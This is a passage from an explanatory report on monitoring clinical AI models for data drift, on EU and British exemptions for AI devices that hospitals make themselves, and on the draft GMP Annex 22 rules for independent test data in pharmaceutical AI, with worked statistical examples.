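- Outputs: the same test compares the network's 14 probabilities for older and newer images.
- Images and outputs combined.

Only the accuracy measure needs the radiologists' reports. The statistical test, called maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two batches of images are, then shuffles the images between the batches at random many times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one. If it is small, the batches probably differ, and the team treated a value below 0.05 as drift.

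For the pandemic, the team compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, leaving a 30-day gap between the periods. When the hospitals took too few X-rays, the team lengthened the periods.

The average AUROC barely changed during the first wave of COVID-19. The combined test of input and output statistics still detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the wave, though with a delay.

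The network may have gone on recognising its 14 findings as well as before, as the stable AUROC suggested. COVID-19 was not one of them, so failing to identify it did not count as an error. The AUROC therefore could not show whether a model with no category for the new disease was still fit for use, which was the most important question in March 2020. An alarm from the input test would have given staff a reason to ask it.

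Averaging also hid changes. When the team increased the share of patients from one hospital site in a separate experiment, the overall scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings moved more. Tracking every finding separately is more sensitive, but the scores are noisy and someone has to review them all.

The test's ability to detect drift depended heavily on sample size. To simulate gradual drift, Kore and colleagues replaced part of the newer batch with patients from a single group. With 4,000 images per batch, the combined test detected an increase in men once the replacements made up 40% of the batch. If half of the patients were men initially, their share would have risen to 70%. With 500 images, the test missed even the largest increase they tried. A large radiology provider may take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one needs months.

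Yet 500 images were enough to detect COVID-19, so no single sample size suits every kind of drift. Sensitivity also varied between patient groups. Even with 4,000 images, the test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase in those over 65. The researchers could not explain the difference. In a hospital with mostly elderly patients, the absence of an alert is therefore weak evidence that no drift has occurred.

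Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier research, extended it to patient records in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025). Their model estimated the risk of dying in hospital within two weeks for 143,049 patients in seven Toronto-area hospitals. When they compared the whole pandemic with earlier years, their output-based test found no drift. A long comparison period can dilute a short, sharp change, and a 14-day rolling window did detect drift in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown.

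Staff would have struggled to guess which changes mattered. Two of the hospitals upgraded their troponin test, which detects heart damage, and the monitor detected no shift. At another hospital, doctors ordered fewer BNP tests, used for heart failure, and fewer D-dimer tests, used for blood clots. The monitor detected both changes as drift, and the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12.

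Subasri and colleagues also retrained the model whenever the monitor detected drift. They report that this raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with leaving the model unchanged. That figure is hard to believe. The AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, close to guessing, but elsewhere the paper reports that it scored 0.75 to 0.87 for various groups of diagnoses. Retraining plausibly helped, but the reported gain is not a reliable measure of how much.

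### Setting up a monitor

Only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for monitoring them after deployment, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025). Hospitals often have to write their own plans. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach at Stanford Health Care, where each plan states what to measure, when to review it, who must act and what they should do.

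Anyone monitoring a medical model has to choose what to measure. Stanford monitors whether the system runs properly, whether its outputs are still accurate and whether it still benefits patients and clinicians. Some useful checks are very simple. Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *RAISE*, recommend confirming that a scan is of the right type and shows the right body part before a model processes it. Dolin and colleagues advise testing separately for a change in the data and a loss of performance, so that staff do not take one as proof of the other.

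**The hospital should fix a reference period**, a stretch of data that counts as normal, ideally one in which it has checked the model's accuracy. The period should be long enough to include seasonal variation. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, monitors with too few reference patients raised more false alarms than intended. With a rolling reference, like the one in the chest X-ray study, the test stops detecting a difference once COVID-19 patients appear in both the older and the newer batch, even though conditions at the hospital are still far from those in which it validated the model. A rolling comparison can also miss slow drift altogether.

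**Compute a statistic.** A common choice for comparing two periods is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides a quantity into bins, such as age groups, and calculates

PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p/q)

where q is a bin's share of patients in the reference period, p is its share now, ln is the natural logarithm and Σ means adding up the results for all bins. Suppose the share of patients under 65 falls from 70% to 50%.

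| Age group | Reference share (q) | Recent share (p) | (p − q) ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.067 |
| 65 and over | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.102 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

Bins that grow and bins that shrink both add to the PSI, so changes cannot cancel out. Under a popular rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means the distribution is stable and one above 0.25 means it has shifted a lot, so 0.17 falls in between. But the rule doesn't account for sample size. With ten bins and only 50 recent patients, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly 0.18.

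**Choosing an alarm threshold.** A control chart plots a statistic over time between limits that it should rarely cross while conditions are stable. If a model normally flags 10% of the 400 patients a hospital sees each month, the monthly rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Limits three standard deviations from the average, at 5.5% and 14.5%, produce a false alarm about once every 370 months. But if the true rate rises to 13%, the chart takes more than five months on average to raise an alarm. Limits at two standard deviations cut that delay to about two months but produce a false alarm about every 22 months, so a hospital with 50 such charts would get more than two false alarms a month.

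A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, handles this trade-off better when a change is small but lasting. Each month, the analyst subtracts the expected figure and an allowance for ordinary variation from the observed figure, then adds the result to a running total that cannot drop below zero. With an expected rate of 10%, an allowance of 1.5 percentage points and an alarm level of 4, monthly rates of 12%, 13%, 12% and 14% produce totals of 0.5, 2, 2.5 and 5, so the alarm goes off in the fourth month. None of those rates exceeds the 14.5% limit. These settings produce false alarms no more often than that limit does, and they detect a rise to 13% after a little over three months on average.

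In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) applied CUSUM charts to two commercial chest X-ray products in a simulated deployment at two British NHS trusts. For each finding, such as an enlarged aorta, they estimated how often the software should report it given the patient's age and sex. They then simulated 5,000 histories without drift and set the alarm limit so that about 5% of them would cross it. Some of the researchers work for the company behind the monitoring platform.

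At the first trust, where the platform processed 898 X-rays, the charts signalled drift for three findings from one product and one finding from the other. Some of these signals may be due to chance, because the team did not correct for the number of charts. With a 5% false-alarm risk per chart, 20 charts would produce one false alarm on average.

The platform also marked 78 of the 898 images as unusual. About 90% of those had real quality problems, such as bad positioning, so the check could help radiographers. But the count is weak evidence about the overall quality of the trust's images. The researchers set the threshold using the scores of these same images, at a level that slightly less than a tenth would exceed, so a set of excellent images would have produced a similar count.

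The Institute for Healthcare Improvement reports that some organisations make a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional jointly responsible for each model. Together they have the right mix of knowledge, but one of them still needs the authority to switch the model off. Someone also needs to look after the monitoring data. Luis and colleagues could not analyse the inputs or outputs at the second British trust because the platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, before they had extracted it.

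Staff should plan in advance how they will respond to an alarm. They should first investigate, because the cause may be a broken data feed, which retraining would not fix. If the model still ranks patients well but its probabilities are too high or too low, recalibration may be enough. If the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, the model probably needs retraining and then a new validation. Staff should withdraw the model, at least temporarily, if its errors could injure patients before the cause is found, and the plan should cover how clinicians will work without it.

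*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) warns that retraining a model too often can make it unstable, but that its performance decays if it is retrained too rarely. Subasri and colleagues got their best results by updating on the latest 60 days of data. Longer training periods made the model lose what it had learned earlier.

### Why the readings can mislead

The most direct way to test a model is to check whether its predictions come true, but outcomes are often known only after a delay. A hospital cannot score a prediction of readmission within 30 days until the 30 days are over, and an expert may then have to review the record. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 framework for evaluating clinical AI, recommends monitoring indirect signals in the meantime, such as the spread of predicted risks, and regularly revalidating the model on new patients.

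Another option is to check individual cases. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes a way to monitor software that detects bleeding in the brain. A group of other models assesses the same scan and warns the clinician when confidence in the software's answer is low. The clinician gets this warning immediately, without waiting for a confirmed diagnosis. However, models trained on similar scans can make the same mistake as the software, in which case the system may not give a warning.

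Hospitals that save money by checking only a small sample of cases can also miss a rise in errors when their patients change but the sample doesn't. Kore and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which 8% of a model's alerts for men are false, as are 20% of its alerts for women. The hospital tolerates a false-alert rate of up to 10%. Each month, staff review 90 alerts for men and 10 for women, which matches the hospital's mix of patients, and they measure a rate of 9.2%. If the patients later become 90% women and staff keep reviewing the same mix, the measured rate stays at 9.2% while the true rate rises to 18.8%. By also checking the model's inputs, staff would see that they need to change the sample.

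Treatment prompted by a model's predictions can change the outcomes used to check them. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) discusses a model that predicts unplanned readmission. Suppose it correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk. Nurses follow up all of them after discharge, which halves the risk, and 20 return instead of 40. The model then appears to overestimate risk, although it was right about what would have happened without the extra care. If engineers retrain it on these records, the new version may rate similar patients as low-risk, and those patients could miss the follow-up that would have helped keep them out of hospital.

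Feng and colleagues propose monitoring only untreated patients and comparing those with the same predicted risk. This works if, among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat does not depend on anything else that affects the outcome. If the decision does depend on something else, such as a symptom missing from the model's inputs, the method can still work as long as the resulting bias stays constant over time.

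The method can be slow to detect deterioration when clinicians trust the model too much. In one simulation, they treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, leaving few untreated high-risk patients to monitor. When the model deteriorated mainly for high-risk patients, the alarm came much later than with less trusting clinicians. To address this, a hospital could withhold the model's advice for a random group of patients where this is ethical, but that would be hard to justify for a model that prevents deaths.

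Doctors' judgements are a problematic standard for a similar reason. At the second British trust, four radiology trainees reviewed the software's results in ten sessions over three months. The fitted trend in their agreement with it rose from about 70% to about 83%. Without independent diagnoses, Luis and colleagues could not tell whether the trainees had learned when to trust the software or had become less critical. If a hospital measures the software's accuracy against reports by doctors who have seen its answers, doctors who defer to it make it look more accurate.

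Input monitors avoid these problems because they don't need outcomes, but they don't show whether a shift is harmful. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) tested this with changes whose effects were known in advance. A typical image classifier converts an X-ray into hundreds of internal numbers and combines them into its predictions. The researchers altered the internal numbers in ways that the final step ignores, so the predictions stayed the same. In all six tests, a monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm and a monitor of the outputs did not.

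An additional experiment with two other networks shifted the predictions directly. The four larger shifts made the predicted probabilities less accurate. The output monitor detected all four, but the monitor of the internal numbers detected none of them. A hospital relying on the internal monitor would have overlooked these harmful shifts while investigating harmless changes.

The changes were artificial, and the two networks in the main experiment were less accurate than the researchers had required in advance. The results show that such errors can occur, but not how often they do in hospitals.

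To detect some failures, a hospital needs data on patient outcomes, even if the data arrives late and covers only a sample of patients. Suppose the hospital adopts a better treatment and the same kinds of patients now recover more often. The inputs look the same, so the model makes the same predictions as before, and these are now wrong. No statistic calculated from inputs and outputs alone can detect this.

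### Testing the monitor itself

If a monitor has never raised an alarm, the model may be sound or the monitor may not work. A hospital can test the monitor by replaying old data that contain a known change. The analyst feeds the records to the monitor in their original order and uses only the outcomes that staff would have had by each date. The time from the change to the first alarm is the detection delay. Alarms during stable periods are false alarms.

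Feng and colleagues used records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco to simulate monitoring their nausea calculator through the pandemic. They trained the model on data up to May 2019, froze it, used 200 later patients as the reference and started monitoring in mid-December 2019. The chart began to climb in about May 2020, but the alarm came roughly half a year later, even though the researchers had accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm. A stricter limit on false alarms would have delayed it further.

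The May date comes from the chart, since nobody knows exactly when the calculator began to deteriorate. The analyst can get a cleaner measurement by inserting an artificial change into real records on a chosen date, as Kore and colleagues did when they added patients from one group. Changes of different sizes are useful because a monitor that detects a pandemic may still miss a gradual change in patients' ages.

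Measuring a monitor's false alarm rate takes many stable periods. Badea and colleagues ran each of their monitors on 30 pairs of unaltered samples and got one or two false alarms per monitor, close to the 5% they had aimed for. But two alarms in 30 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 22%. Simulation allows far more runs, but the results are useful only if the simulated patients resemble real ones.

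If a hospital updates its model regularly, the replay should include the updates. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, retraining delayed the typical alarm by 80 patients after a large change, because the model partly adapted while the monitor was still gathering evidence. After a small change, retraining often repaired the model before any alarm was due, so no alarm was needed.

A replay tests only the statistics. A hospital would have to run a drill with a planted fault to find out whether anyone reads the alarm and acts on it.

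## Rules for medical software that hospitals make for themselves

When a hospital trains a model to help diagnose its patients, it becomes the manufacturer of a medical device. In the European Union, a company selling the same software would normally need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices against the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Article 5(5) of that regulation exempts hospitals that make devices for their own patients, provided they meet certain conditions. Great Britain has a similar exemption, and both leave most of the checking to the hospital.

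### What the exemption removes and what it requires

The regulation sorts devices into classes by risk. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* (Freyer, Cobbaert et al., 2026) explains that software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually falls into a class that a notified body must assess. A device that passes gets the CE mark, which allows the company to sell it in the EU. A significant change to the model can require a new assessment, so companies often sell a model that stays fixed.

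A hospital that uses the exemption needs neither a notified body nor a CE mark. It can also retrain its model without a new outside assessment, which is useful if its monitoring detects drift. It still has to meet the relevant safety and performance requirements in Annex I of the regulation. For example, it must manage risks throughout the device's life and regularly weigh the benefits against them.

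The remaining conditions are set out below as the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) interprets them in its *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023). The MDCG represents the member states, and its guidance is not legally binding.

1. The hospital makes and uses the device itself and does not transfer it to another legal entity. Staff may use software remotely, but an app that patients use at home does not qualify.
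2. It does not manufacture the device on an industrial scale.
3. It can justify why no equivalent CE-marked device on the market meets its patients' specific needs, or meets them well enough. Saving money is not enough of a reason.
4. It works under an appropriate quality management system, meaning documented procedures for matters such as responsibilities, risks, production and monitoring.
5. It documents the device's purpose, design, production and performance in enough detail for the national authority to check them against Annex I, and it answers the authority's requests for information.
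6. It publishes a declaration that identifies the device and confirms that it meets Annex I, or explains which requirements it does not fully meet.
7. It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects any faults.

Some of these conditions are poorly suited to software. The regulation does not define "industrial scale". MDCG advises authorities to consider the volume of production, the commercial aspects and the manufacturing process, and says a hospital should not make more devices than it needs. This limit could restrict a hospital that makes braces, but it probably has little effect on software, because a single copy of a model can analyse every scan in a hospital group.

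The ban on transfers depends on ownership. Several hospitals in different places can form one legal entity, and a single hospital building can contain more than one entity. A group that is one legal entity could therefore use a model at ten sites with very different patients, but could not transfer it to an independent hospital across the road from one of them. The sepsis studies found that a model's accuracy can vary between hospitals in the same system, so the model may not suit all ten sites even though they share an owner.

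A hospital can also become a manufacturer without training a model from scratch. According to MDCG, the exemption's conditions apply when a hospital turns an existing device into a new one or gives a CE-marked product a new medical purpose.

### An invented example

Suppose a hospital's doctors often miss strokes at the back of the brain, which can cause dizziness instead of the more familiar weakness in the face or arm. The hospital wants to train a model on its own scans to flag these strokes.

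The hospital first has to look for a certified alternative, for example in EUDAMED, the EU's database of medical devices. There is already a market for stroke software, and the NHS uses AI to spot strokes, according to the British government press release *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). If the hospital's model only did what certified products do, the hospital would struggle to justify it. But if every certified product available in its country looks only for blocked arteries at the front of the brain, the hospital can reasonably argue that none of them is equivalent, because MDCG's criteria for equivalence include the clinical purpose, the site in the body, the patient population and the type of user.

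The hospital writes down this justification, assesses the risks, tests the model on held-out scans and publishes its declaration. It can start using the model once it has also checked whether national law requires it to notify the authority.

A hospital cannot give a copy of its in-house model to a neighbouring hospital that is a separate legal entity, or give that hospital's staff remote access. It could apply for a CE mark, but it would then have to meet the same requirements as a company. It could also share a written description of how it built the model, because MDCG does not count a written procedure as a device. The neighbour would then train its own model and meet all the conditions itself.

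Sharing only the description has a safety benefit, since the neighbour has to use its own patients' data. But a small hospital that sees few such strokes might end up with a worse model than the one it was not allowed to have. The neighbour could instead send its scans to the first hospital and get the results back. MDCG guidance allows hospitals to exchange patient specimens and results but does not address scans, so the hospitals would need to ask their national authority.

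If a certified product later appears that also detects strokes at the back of the brain, the hospital does not have to switch its own model off that day. MDCG says the original justification remains valid for the time when the hospital started, but the hospital must now review it. If the product is at least equivalent and meets the patients' needs, the hospital should begin moving to it, though the guidance sets no deadline.

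The hospital itself makes the comparison. Suppose it runs both models on 60 scans showing these strokes, and its own model finds 51 (85%) while the certified product finds 49 (82%). With so few cases, a gap of two strokes could easily be chance, but the hospital could still cite the result as a reason to keep its own model. If some of the 60 scans had also been used to train the hospital's model, the comparison would unfairly favour it, and only someone who checked the records would know.

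### How the exemption meets the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of "high-risk" AI. They must use sufficiently representative data, look for bias, and design the system so that it records events automatically and people can oversee it.

MDCG's *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025), which the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board also endorsed, lists devices that hospitals make under Article 5(5) of the MDR or IVDR as not meeting the conditions for high-risk status. Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, medical AI is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one and a notified body has to assess it. Hospital-made devices under Article 5(5) don't need that assessment.

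A stroke model from a company can therefore count as high-risk while an identical one from a hospital does not, even though an error in either could injure a patient just as badly. The Act's bans on certain AI practices and its transparency duties for certain systems apply whatever the device's class.

The FAQ, like MDCG's other guidance, is not binding, and its table covers only Article 6(1). The Act also has a separate list of high-risk uses, including triage of emergency patients. A hospital that used its stroke model to decide which patients doctors see first would have to check whether that list applies.

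The exemption matters because, as MDCG acknowledges, the device regulations do not explicitly address risks specific to AI. A hospital must still manage its model's risks under Annex I, and a competent team would look for bias and drift as part of that. But the rules that apply to the hospital do not spell out those checks for a less experienced team.

For now, companies do not have to meet the high-risk duties for medical devices either. Freyer and colleagues report that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment adopted in July 2026, postponed these duties to August 2028. The amendment also allows the European Commission to limit the duties where device law already gives equivalent protection, and the Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027. The rules for bought and hospital-made models may therefore differ less than under the original Act.

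### Proposals to loosen the conditions

In December 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the device regulations. Under the proposal, the first hospital in the stroke example could give its model to the neighbour if public health, patient safety or patient health justified it. The hospital's exemption would end ten years after an equivalent certified product appeared. The law firm Gleiss Lutz notes that the proposal would also reduce hospitals' duties to inform the authorities.

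Freyer and colleagues expect the changes to help hospitals develop and share tools, and the ten-year period would make it less risky to invest in a development team. But they object that the conditions would hardly restrict software. Every medical device is meant to serve patient health, so "patient health" could justify almost any transfer. A hospital could also add a feature to its model and argue that no equivalent exists. A model could stay in routine use for years without the outside oversight that applies to commercial products.

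The paper also warns that companies could get software to patients without having it certified, by supplying it to hospitals that put it into service under their own responsibility. One of its authors works for Philips, which sells medical devices and would compete with such software. However, two others, Anett Schönfelder and Stephen Gilbert, have also written in favour of in-house development, so the criticism does not come only from commercial rivals.

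A draft report from the European Parliament's public health committee would go further than the Commission by applying Annex I to hospitals in a "proportionate" way and dropping the public declaration. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* reported in November 2026 that Parliament would vote on the reform in December.

### Great Britain

British device law exempts laboratory tests that hospitals make themselves, but not software. Hospitals have long relied on guidance that extended the exemption to other devices, and the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), accepts this. MHRA's *General information on the Health Institution Exemption*, updated in January 2026, says hospitals that follow its guidelines should treat the exemption as covering all medical devices. The agency intends to introduce formal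 regulations later. Northern Ireland follows the EU's guidance instead.

The British conditions on location are stricter in one respect. Staff must use the device on the premises of the hospital that made it or in the immediate vicinity. The hospital cannot transfer it to another legal entity, even for free, although the MHRA is considering whether to allow such transfers.

The MHRA's December 2025 guidance lists five principles for hospitals: maintain a quality management system, keep devices traceable, meet the essential requirements, keep technical documentation and monitor performance. The MHRA only encourages hospitals to check whether a suitable product already exists, whereas the EU requires a justification. But the MHRA expects hospitals to tell patients when they have made a device under the exemption.

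The MHRA also allows a hospital to hire another organisation to help make the device, but the hospital remains responsible and must control the work, for example through regular audits. This partly addresses the worry that companies will use hospitals to avoid certification, though it depends on the hospital having staff who can judge the supplier's work. The MHRA still treats a hospital as a user if it adapts a bought device within the manufacturer's instructions, so fine-tuning a sepsis model as its supplier intended would probably not make the hospital its manufacturer.

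The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA launched in 2025, published its recommendations for broader reform in September 2026. It mainly concluded that regulation should be more proportionate, cover a product's whole life and involve the whole health system. According to *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a summary by the health technology news site HTN, the commission wants manufacturers, hospitals, professionals and regulators to have distinct responsibilities, and contracts between manufacturers and hospitals to state who controls which risks. It also recommends more regular performance reporting, fines for manufacturers that break the rules, and staged approval, in which new products could first be used at hospitals that can show they are ready for AI.

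HTN's summary describes no separate rules for hospital-made tools, and shared responsibility is hard to apply to them. A contract can protect patients because the buyer has reason to hold the supplier to it. A hospital that makes its own tool would need to separate the roles of maker and user internally, for instance by letting clinicians outside the development team refuse or withdraw the model.

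The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October 2026, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026).

### Whether hospitals should judge their own devices

One argument for the exemption is that companies do not make devices for every patient, so some patients would have no suitable device without it. MDCG gives the example of a hospital that treats children when the available products are meant only for adults. Freyer and colleagues report that the cost of meeting EU device rules has led manufacturers to withdraw products, especially those for rare conditions.

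Tools that hospitals build themselves may also fit their work better. *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation* (Schönfelder, Eberlein-Gonska and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers often design AI far from clinical practice and overlook how a particular hospital works, so staff resist the software or find ways around it that can endanger patients. The paper proposes involving clinicians, employee representatives and technical staff from the start. Its framework draws on workshops and earlier literature, so it is not evidence that hospital-made tools injure fewer people.

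The main objection is that the hospital itself decides whether a certified product is good enough, whether the evidence for its own model is sufficient and when to withdraw that model. National law can add checks. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence*, a paper on a custom-built tool for detecting eye disease, describes an in-house authorisation in Spain that restricts a device to local use. The paper recommends that a hospital build its own tool only if it has the resources and finds no suitable product, and warns that the regulatory work is unavoidable.

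When a hospital starts using a device it made itself, EU authorities can request the design, the safety and performance data, the expected benefit and the justification for not buying a certified product. Later they can ask how the device has performed in routine use, what incidents and complaints there have been, and what the hospital did about them. For the stroke model, it would be useful to request the number of strokes in the held-out test scans, the results for each scanner and patient group, and a record of every monitoring alarm with the response to it. A hospital that had tested and monitored its model properly could supply these quickly.

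However, an authority can ask only about devices it knows exist. MDCG leaves it to national law whether hospitals must notify the authority of a new device or report incidents, so Article 5(5) produces no European count of hospital-made devices or their failures. Someone could try to compile a list from the declarations that hospitals publish, but Parliament's draft would remove that source. In Britain, the MHRA asks for safety concerns to be reported through its Yellow Card scheme. Those reports can reveal a dangerous device, but calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many devices are in use and how often they are used.

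Even a complete reporting system would miss some failures. If the model fails to flag a stroke and the doctor misses it too, staff may record a late diagnosis without connecting it to the software. To find such cases, the hospital has to go back through the records of patients with confirmed strokes and check whether the model flagged their first scans.

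## Independent test data in drug manufacturing

A drug manufacturer that builds AI for its own factory judges its own work, much as a hospital does when it makes its own device. But drug factories operate under good manufacturing practice (GMP), a set of rules on premises, staff, procedures and records, and inspectors visit to check that companies follow them. The company must therefore be able to show inspectors how it tested a model.

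In July 2025 European regulators published a draft of *Annex 22*, which would add a chapter on AI to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines. Inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and its national counterparts wrote it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of medicines inspectorates from inside and outside the EU. The draft is only six pages long, but it is unusually specific about how to test a model and how to keep the test data away from the people who build it. A company that buys its model would need to have and review the same documentation as one that trains its own.

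The draft covers AI in "critical" applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that are static, meaning they do not learn while in use, and deterministic, meaning identical inputs always give identical outputs.

### Describing the task and setting the pass mark

Suppose a company fills glass vials with an injectable drug. A few vials contain a particle, such as a splinter of glass, a fibre or a flake of metal, which could injure a patient. Some countries require companies to inspect every filled vial. *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), a paper from IFPMA, the international drug industry association, says that inspection by staff can create a bottleneck and that conventional inspection software often rejects many good vials. The company therefore trains a neural network on photographs of its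 own vials to accept or reject each one.

Under the draft, the company first describes the model's intended use and the full range of inputs it will receive, including rare ones. For the vials, that range covers every vial size, fill level and type of particle, as well as harmless things that look like particles, such as air bubbles and scratches on the glass. The company divides this range into subgroups, for example by type of defect or production line. Someone who knows the inspection process well must take responsibility for the description and approve it before acceptance testing starts.

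The company then chooses its measures of performance and sets acceptance criteria. For the vials, the obvious measures are sensitivity (the share of defective vials the model rejects) and specificity (the share of good vials it accepts). The company may not set the pass mark below what its current inspection achieves, so it has to know how well its human inspectors do. In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, an opinion article in a trade magazine, Drapeau (2026) argues that most organisations have never measured this.

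A company can measure its inspectors' sensitivity by hiding 200 vials with known particles among ordinary ones. If the inspectors reject 180 of them, their measured sensitivity is 90%, though with 200 vials the true figure could plausibly be from 85% to 93%. The result also depends on who was inspecting and when. Running the test at the end of a night shift would give a lower baseline, and so an easier pass mark for the company's model.

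ISPE (2025), a professional society for pharmaceutical engineers, objected in its comments on the draft that a direct comparison is sometimes impossible, because introducing AI can change the process around it. Vial inspection does allow a comparison, but an average can hide an important difference between people and software. Suppose a worn part starts shedding metal flakes into the vials. Inspectors who catch 90% of the flakes will soon notice that something is wrong and stop the line. A model might catch 95% of particles overall but no metal flakes, and so pass every affected vial in the batch. The draft allows different criteria for different subgroups, and a separate minimum detection rate for metal flakes would prevent this.

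### Assembling the test data

The test data should represent the whole intended use, with every subgroup included and large enough to give a reliable result. This is difficult because defects are rare. If one vial in 1,000 contains a particle, the company has to search about 300,000 vials to find 300 defective ones. It would probably put particles into clean vials instead, which also makes the correct answer certain. But planted particles may be easier to see than those that get in by accident.

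Someone has to label each vial taken from production as good or defective. The draft recommends checking these labels carefully, for example with several independent experts or laboratory tests. If a single inspector did the labelling and overlooked a particle, the vial would count as good. A model that found the particle would then lose points for a false rejection, while a model that overlooked the same particles as the inspector would score perfectly.

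The company must also document and justify any data it leaves out. For example, removing blurred photographs raises the test score, but the camera on the production line will keep producing them. The draft advises against using test data made by generative AI.

### Keeping the test data from the developers

Held-out test data gives an unbiased estimate of a model's performance only if it has had no influence on the model. Under the PIC/S draft, a company can either collect the test data after it has finished developing the model, or split the data before training starts and restrict access to the test portion. Collecting later gives stronger protection because the test data does not exist during development.

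If the company splits its data, the developers must never have had access to the test portion. The company stores that portion in only one place, and software logs everyone who opens or changes it. The draft generally extends this separation to physical objects. If the same scratched vial appears in both a training photograph and a test photograph, the model may recognise the scratch and classify the vial correctly without detecting the particle in it.

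The company must also record which data it has used for testing, when and how many times. The count matters because every test result contains some luck. Suppose the pass mark is a sensitivity of 97%, measured on 300 defective vials, and the company has a model whose true sensitivity is 95%. It should fail, since on average it misses 15 vials and may miss only nine. But it has about a 6.5% chance of missing nine or fewer. If the team tests ten versions that are all equally mediocre, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is

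1 − (1 − 0.065)¹⁰ ≈ 0.49

or about one in two. The winning version is no better than the others, and its score will probably fall back towards 95% in production. In practice, versions from the same team miss many of the same vials, so the chance is lower than this, but it still rises with every attempt.

Developers can make the test result even less reliable by learning from the failures. If they look at the 15 vials the model missed and adjust it until it catches them, its score on these 300 vials rises, but its score on other vials may rise much less. Teams need repeated feedback while choosing between versions, and they normally get it from a separate "validation" set, which they can use as often as they like. The draft sets no limit on how often a company may reuse its final test data, but an inspector who sees from the record that the team tested eleven times before passing can ask for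 a new test on fresh vials.

### Separating staff in a small team

The draft also expects companies to keep anyone who has had access to the test data from training the same model. This is harder than restricting access to the files, and a small in-house team may not have enough people to do it. Suppose the vial company has two engineers and a technician. Only the technician can plant particles realistically, so the technician prepares both the training vials and the test vials. One of the engineers helps photograph the test vials, notices that many contain pale fibres just below the stopper, and later collects more training images showing the same defect. The test then no longer measures how well the model detects defects that its developers did not expect, even though nobody has copied a file and the access log shows no improper access.

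Where full separation is impossible, the draft allows a person who may have seen the test data to work on training the model only together with a colleague who has not. The colleague can stop the partner from opening test files and can question a sudden request for many pictures of fibres. However, the colleague cannot see what the partner remembers, and may be too junior to object. Pairing also takes two people's time, and it is impossible if everyone on the team has seen the data. In that case, the company could ask its quality department or another factory to prepare a new set of test vials. This would be better than pairing wherever the company can afford it, because memories of the old vials would matter much less.

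ISPE accepts the principle of independent test data but says the detailed measures could be "very difficult to apply in practice". In one comment, it proposes deleting everything after the statement of principle. In the next, it proposes keeping the access log and the ban on copies, and extending the separation to the people who collect the data. The objection has some merit for small teams, but with the principle alone, an inspector would have little to check beyond the company's assurance that it had complied.

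### How many vials are enough

The draft requires "adequate statistical confidence" without giving a number. For a model that makes no errors in its test, the 3/n rule of thumb applies, and it follows from a short calculation. If the model misses a share p of defective vials, the chance that it catches all of n defective vials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

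(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

With 300 defective vials and no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is 3/300, or 1%, and any misses would raise it. A model that misses 1% of particles would still pass such a test without a miss about one time in twenty. The company can therefore claim only that the miss rate is below about 1%, even though the model caught every defective vial in the test.

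| Defective vials tested | Missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Only defective vials count towards n, because a clean vial has no defect to miss. The bound also applies only to the group as a whole. If the 300 vials contain 50 each of six types of particle, a perfect score supports a miss rate below about 6% for each type. To support a rate below 1% for every type, the company needs about 300 vials of each, or 1,800 in total.

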